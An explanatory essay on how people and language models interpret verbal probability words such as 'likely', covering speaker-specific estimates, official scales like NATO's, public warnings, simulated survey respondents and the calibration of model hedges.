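Suppose the doctor has said "likely" on *k* earlier occasions and revealed the intended number each time, with an average of *m*. Let *μ* be the average across all speakers, and *r* the within-person variance divided by the between-person variance. If both kinds of variation follow bell curves, the best estimate of what the doctor means this time is

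(*k* × *m* + *r* × *μ*) / (*k* + *r*)

The two variances were roughly equal in the 1988 experiment with chance displays, which makes *r* about 1. If speakers in general average 70 and this doctor has averaged 50, the estimate is 60 after one example and 54 after four, when the general average has a weight of one fifth.

The examples should come from similar situations, because context can shift a word's meaning. But these shifts may be smaller than the differences between people. The number readers gave a doctor's "possibly" was only 8 points higher for deafness than for insomnia.

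Karelitz and Budescu (2004), in *You Say "Probable" and I Say "Likely"*, tested ways to convert a forecaster's words for probability into a decision maker's. In three studies, participants judged the probabilities of events in both words and numbers. The researchers measured how often two people's phrases for the same event matched, with and without conversion. Every conversion method significantly reduced the error rate.

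A simple version converts each of the speaker's phrases into the listener's phrase for the closest number. Here are two invented vocabularies.

| Chance | Doctor's phrase | Patient's phrase |
|---|---|---|
| About 30% | Possible | Possible |
| About 60% | Likely | Fairly likely |
| About 80% | Very likely | Likely |

A good translation removes differences in vocabulary and leaves real disagreements visible. The method converts the doctor's "likely" into "fairly likely" and "very likely" into "likely". Suppose the doctor and the patient judge ten events. They agree that two have a chance of about 30 percent, four about 60 percent and three about 80 percent, but the doctor puts the tenth at 60 percent and the patient puts it at 80. Without conversion, their phrases match only for the two events they both call "possible" and for the tenth, which they both call "likely" although they disagree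 about its chance. With conversion, their phrases match for the nine events on which they agree and differ for the tenth.

Grantome, a database of research grants, describes a project to build a "Linguistic Probability Translator" that would do this for one or many experts at once and preserve the phrases' non-numerical meanings.

A listener seldom has any record of a speaker's words and numbers. With no such examples, *k* is 0 and the formula gives *μ*, the population average, as the best estimate of what the speaker means. This average should cover people who use the word in that setting, such as doctors writing to patients, and not people who read it. The patient can also ask the doctor what number the word stands for.

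### Choosing a word for a large audience

Suppose a town council plans to warn residents that a flood is "likely", and residents will move their cars if they think the chance is at least 65 percent. If they interpret the word as the ten invented readers do, four in ten will leave their cars where they are, because four of the readers put "likely" at 50, 55, 60 and 60. The ten readers' average is 69, which would wrongly suggest that all the residents will move their cars.

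The same thing happens at other thresholds.

| Chance needed to act | What the mean of 69 suggests | Readers who act |
|---|---|---|
| 55% | Everyone acts | 9 of 10 |
| 65% | Everyone acts | 6 of 10 |
| 75% | Nobody acts | 4 of 10 |
| 85% | Nobody acts | 1 of 10 |

The council therefore needs the full reader distribution, which a model can give in a single reply. The council can then use it to compare wordings. If every reader puts "very likely" 10 points higher than "likely", nine of the ten will move their cars. But if the council's own estimate is 70 percent, "very likely" overstates it, because readers take the phrase to mean 79 percent on average. The distribution shows this trade-off, but the council still has to decide whether to accept it.

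Part of a survey's spread arises within each person, so the spread can exaggerate how much readers disagree. That matters for interpreting one speaker, but not for a single warning. On the day of the flood, about four in ten residents will take the chance to be below 65 percent, whether or not the same people would have done so a week earlier. Misreadings belong in the distribution too, since residents who miss an "un-" in a survey may also miss it in a warning. Only errors specific to surveys, such as accidentally moving the slider to the wrong number, should be removed.

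#### Official scales

Some organisations try to reduce the spread by fixing a range for each word. Mandel and Irwin reproduce the scale that NATO adopted for intelligence reports in 2016:

| Phrase | Official range |
|---|---|
| Highly likely | More than 90% |
| Likely | 60–90% |
| Even chance | 40–60% |
| Unlikely | 10–40% |
| Highly unlikely | Less than 10% |

If a user asks what "likely" means in a NATO report, a model should answer 60 to 90 percent, because the writer was following a known scale. That scale is a much poorer guide to how the public will understand the report.

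The main evidence comes from climate reports. *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel* (Budescu, Broomell and Por, 2009) describes an experiment in which people read sentences from the panel's reports and estimated the lowest, highest and best values for phrases such as "very likely". One group had no guidance, a second could consult the official table at any time, and a third saw the official range beside each phrase, as in "very likely [90% chance or greater]". According to Mandel and Irwin, the third group agreed best with the official scale and gave the narrowest ranges. Later replications, one of which covered 24 countries and 17 languages, also supported putting the range in the sentence.

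In their own experiment, Mandel and Irwin showed participants the NATO scale before a forecast about 1,000 displaced civilians. The forecast gave the word, the range or both. Answers agreed least with the scale when the forecast gave only the word, and giving both was no better than giving the range alone. People who can see "60%–90%" unsurprisingly answer within that range. The word-only result is more informative because it shows that seeing the scale moments earlier did not have the same effect as seeing the range in the forecast.

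How closely a reader agrees with a scale also depends on the measure used. A reader who takes "even chance" to mean 45 to 55 percent stays within NATO's range but covers only half of it. Wintle and colleagues' measure gives this reader 50 percent overlap, while Mandel and Irwin's gives 100 percent because it doesn't penalise precision. The choice between them depends on whether the scale should set outer limits or convey the whole range. Putting the range beside the word improved agreement on both measures.

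A scale can also start from readers' habits instead of trying to change them. In the supplement to *Improving the communication of uncertainty in climate science and intelligence analysis*, Ho, Budescu and colleagues (2015) report that an evidence-based set of ranges was more effective than the climate panel's official one.

No scale solves the council's problem completely. Even if every resident learned NATO's definition of "likely", they would still not know whether the chance was above 65 percent, because the definition covers 60 to 90 percent. That range is also wider than the middle half of the ten readers' answers. A scale may reduce disagreement about a word by giving everyone the same vague meaning. The council would do better to state its estimate of 70 percent beside the word.

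### Standing in for survey respondents

A researcher who uses a model in place of survey respondents needs distributional pluralism. The model should give each number as often as the population does, and each simulated person's answers to different questions should be consistent with one another.

Even a survey that reports only averages needs the spread of answers to calculate its margin of error. The ten readers' standard deviation is about 12.4 points, so the mean of 100 such readers has a standard error of 1.24. If a model answers 70 a hundred times, the calculated standard error is zero. If it then gives another word 71 a hundred times, the one-point difference looks conclusive, although a real survey of that size could easily have produced it by chance.

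A realistic spread could make invented data look trustworthy. With 10,000 simulated readers, the standard error falls to about 0.12, even if the model's whole distribution is 10 points too high. More requests reduce only the random error from sampling the model, not the error in the model itself. The researcher should still aim to reproduce the spread, but has to check it against real people on some of the questions and report the remaining error, rather than a margin of error based on the number of simulated readers.

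This use also treats mistakes differently from the Overton approach. A reply that presents the reasonable interpretations of "highly unlikely" should leave out an answer of 95 percent, but an imitation of a survey should include it as often as real respondents give it, unless the researcher plans to remove such errors from the real data too.

### Scoring a model's own hedges

When a model writes "the answer is likely copper", a program may need to turn "likely" into a confidence score. That score should be how often the model is right when it uses the word. If 55 out of 100 such answers are correct, the score should be 0.55, even if every reader takes "likely" to mean 80 percent. None of the three kinds of pluralism applies, because the score measures the model's accuracy, not anyone's interpretation of the word.

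*"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, a paper from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, introduces a method called VOCAL for learning these scores. The researchers first built a table of human values for 115 expressions from earlier studies, with "likely" at 0.655. They then asked models to answer questions using such expressions, and recorded which answers were correct. An answer's confidence *c* is the average score of the expressions in it. VOCAL adjusts the scores to minimise

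loss = −*z* log *c* − (1 − *z*) log(1 − *c*)

averaged over the answers, where *z* is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. If a word always appears alone, the loss is lowest when its score equals its success rate. A word that accompanies 14 correct answers out of 20 gets 0.70, and one that appears only twice, in two wrong answers, gets 0.

To stabilise the scores of rare expressions, VOCAL adds a penalty when similar expressions have different scores. By default, it measures similarity by shared sequences of three elements. If these are letters, as the shortness of the phrases suggests, "likely" and "unlikely" share four of their six distinct sequences, for a similarity of 0.67, while "likely" and "probable" share none. The penalty would then pull the score of "likely" towards that of its opposite but not that of its synonym.

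VOCAL's learned scores ranked correct answers above incorrect ones more reliably than the human table did. On school mathematics problems, GPT-4o scored about 0.6 with VOCAL and 0.41 with the human table (chance is 0.5). On science questions, it scored 0.700 with VOCAL, compared with 0.663 and 0.648 with two methods based on token probabilities.

This measure depends only on how the scores rank the answers. Halving every score would leave it unchanged, so it can't show that a word's score equals its success rate. The paper also tested GPT-4o's scores as probabilities on three sets of questions. The average gap between confidence and success rate was 0.13, and it fell to 0.03 after a second step that adjusted the scores to the observed results. A program that needs real probabilities should therefore include such a step.

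The scores of individual words are much less reliable. In the published lists for science questions, every GPT-4o score, including the 0 for "likely", is a rounded multiple of 1/31, and every GPT-3.5-Turbo score is a rounded multiple of 1/25. Success rates for words with different numbers of uses would not normally share a denominator, so the lists may contain rescaled values. In that case, the 0 could mark the bottom of the scale rather than a success rate of zero.

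On medical questions, GPT-3.5-Turbo's score was 0.997 for "likely" but 0.008 for "highly likely", and the paper doesn't report how many uses each score is based on. Medical exam questions often ask for the "most likely" cause, so a model may repeat the phrase without expressing any doubt.

The success rate also depends on the questions. GPT-3.5-Turbo's score for "not completely confident" was 0.003 on medical questions and 0.760 on science questions. This variation is reasonable because a confidence score is a prediction about particular answers, which differ in difficulty. A human table hides the variation by giving "likely" the same value in arithmetic and medicine. The remedy is to fit the scores to questions like those the model will face, with enough uses of each word to estimate a rate.

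#### Phrases as distributions

People will also read these hedges without looking up a learned score. *Calibrating Expressions of Certainty* (Wang, Lam and colleagues, 2024) represents each phrase as a distribution over probabilities, to cover variation both within and between readers. "Maybe", for instance, could be a curve that peaks at 50 percent and falls off on both sides.

Whether a writer is well calibrated depends on which meaning of the number we use. Suppose a model uses only one hedge, "likely", and is right 69 percent of the time. If we use the ten readers' mean of 69 for the word, the model has no calibration error. If we use their full distribution, the error is the average distance between 69 and each reader's number, which is 11 points. A reader who takes "likely" to mean 50 percent will find the model right more often than expected, and one who takes it to mean 90 percent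 will find it right less often. Using the distribution counts these misunderstandings as error, whereas they cancel out in the mean.

Wang and colleagues then adjust the choice of words instead of the numbers assigned to them. They calculate how much the calibration error would change if one phrase replaced another, and use this to recommend replacements. For example, they might recommend changing 30 percent of a writer's uses of "likely" to "maybe", without specifying which ones. They warn against taking this too far, since a writer who changed every "present" to "maybe" would convey much less.

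The researchers tested the method on 2,662 pairs of chest X-ray and CT reports, treating the more detailed CT report as the truth. Radiologists tended to be overconfident when they wrote "likely" and underconfident when they wrote "possibly". For edema, the method recommended replacing "present" and "likely" with "may".

For language models, Wang and colleagues compared distributions from Fagen-Ulmschneider's human survey with a set of phrases and distributions that GPT-4o generated. The table gives the calibration error, where 0 is perfect.

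| Model | Science questions, human survey | Science questions, GPT-4o's set | Common misconceptions, human survey | Common misconceptions, GPT-4o's set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.20 | 0.11 | 0.37 | 0.26 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.19 | 0.09 | 0.43 | 0.25 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.22 | 0.13 | 0.44 | 0.30 |

GPT-4o's set did better every time, which supports treating a model's hedges as facts about the model that wrote them. But the two sets contained different phrases as well as different distributions, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the distributions. The models also date from 2024, and newer ones may use hedges differently.

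### What one value per phrase leaves out

Many systems give each phrase a single value or a narrow band. *Probing neural language models for understanding of words of estimative probability* uses the median of Fagen-Ulmschneider's 123 respondents as the "consensual" value. In its test, a model chooses between a phrase whose median is close to a given probability and one whose median is at least 40 points away. A median is good enough for this test because few readers of "likely" disagree by 40 points. But the test can't distinguish a model that assigns "likely" 60 percent from one that assigns it 80.

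Eikema and colleagues use their bands to teach models to hedge. They sample ten answers to a question, measure how often the others don't contradict a given answer, and add to that answer the phrase assigned to that level of agreement. A model trained on such examples learns to hedge without repeated sampling. Training raised OLMo2 13B's score for how well its hedges matched its own consistency from 0.52 to 0.78, where random hedges would score 0.5 and perfect ones 1. Asking the untrained model to express uncertainty raised the score only to 0.58.

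This consistency doesn't guarantee accuracy. A model that gives the same wrong answer every time would learn to label it "certain", so its hedges could match its tendencies and still be poor confidence scores.

Using one phrase per band also ignores how readers differ. If the agreement is exactly 50 percent, the model learns to write "possible". In the earlier group of 20 readers, eight put that word at 5 and the rest at 50, so the average error is 8 × 45 / 20 = 18 points. "About even" would have almost no error, but a system that stores only the medians can't distinguish the two phrases because both medians are 50.

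A sentence has room for only one hedge, so any system has to choose a single phrase, but it can use the full distributions of readers' interpretations to make the choice. For each level of confidence, it could pick the phrase with the smallest average error across readers.

### When to give a range

A single number is useful because it is short, it answers the user's question, and a program can sort by it or compare it with a threshold. Mandel and Irwin cite several studies in which people preferred to state probabilities in words but receive them as numbers. A range can be harder to use because "60 to 80" doesn't show which values are most plausible, and a reader can pick whichever end suits them.

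A single number can be enough, in principle, for one person making one decision. Suppose a forecaster you trust says that rain is "likely", and it seems equally plausible that they mean 60 percent or 80 percent. The chance of rain for your purposes is 0.5 × 60 + 0.5 × 80 = 70 percent. If you take an umbrella whenever the chance is at least 65 percent, you should take one, and knowing the two separate values doesn't change that. The flood warning is different because many people each act on their own interpretation, not on the average.

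The range is useful when you could find out more. If the forecaster means 60 percent, you don't need the umbrella, so asking what they mean might change your decision. Asking would be pointless if the two possibilities were 68 and 72. The reply "70" would be the same in both cases, but "about 70, and speakers commonly mean anything from 60 to 80" shows that the question is worth asking.

A sensible default is a number with a short definition, plus a range when a higher or lower number could change the user's decision. For "likely" in a letter from an unknown doctor, the range should cover what doctors mean by the word. For a public warning, the range should cover how readers interpret the word, and the model should add the share of readers on each side of the threshold. A program that reads a model's hedges can use a single success rate, but whoever maintains the program should also know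 how many answers that rate is based on.
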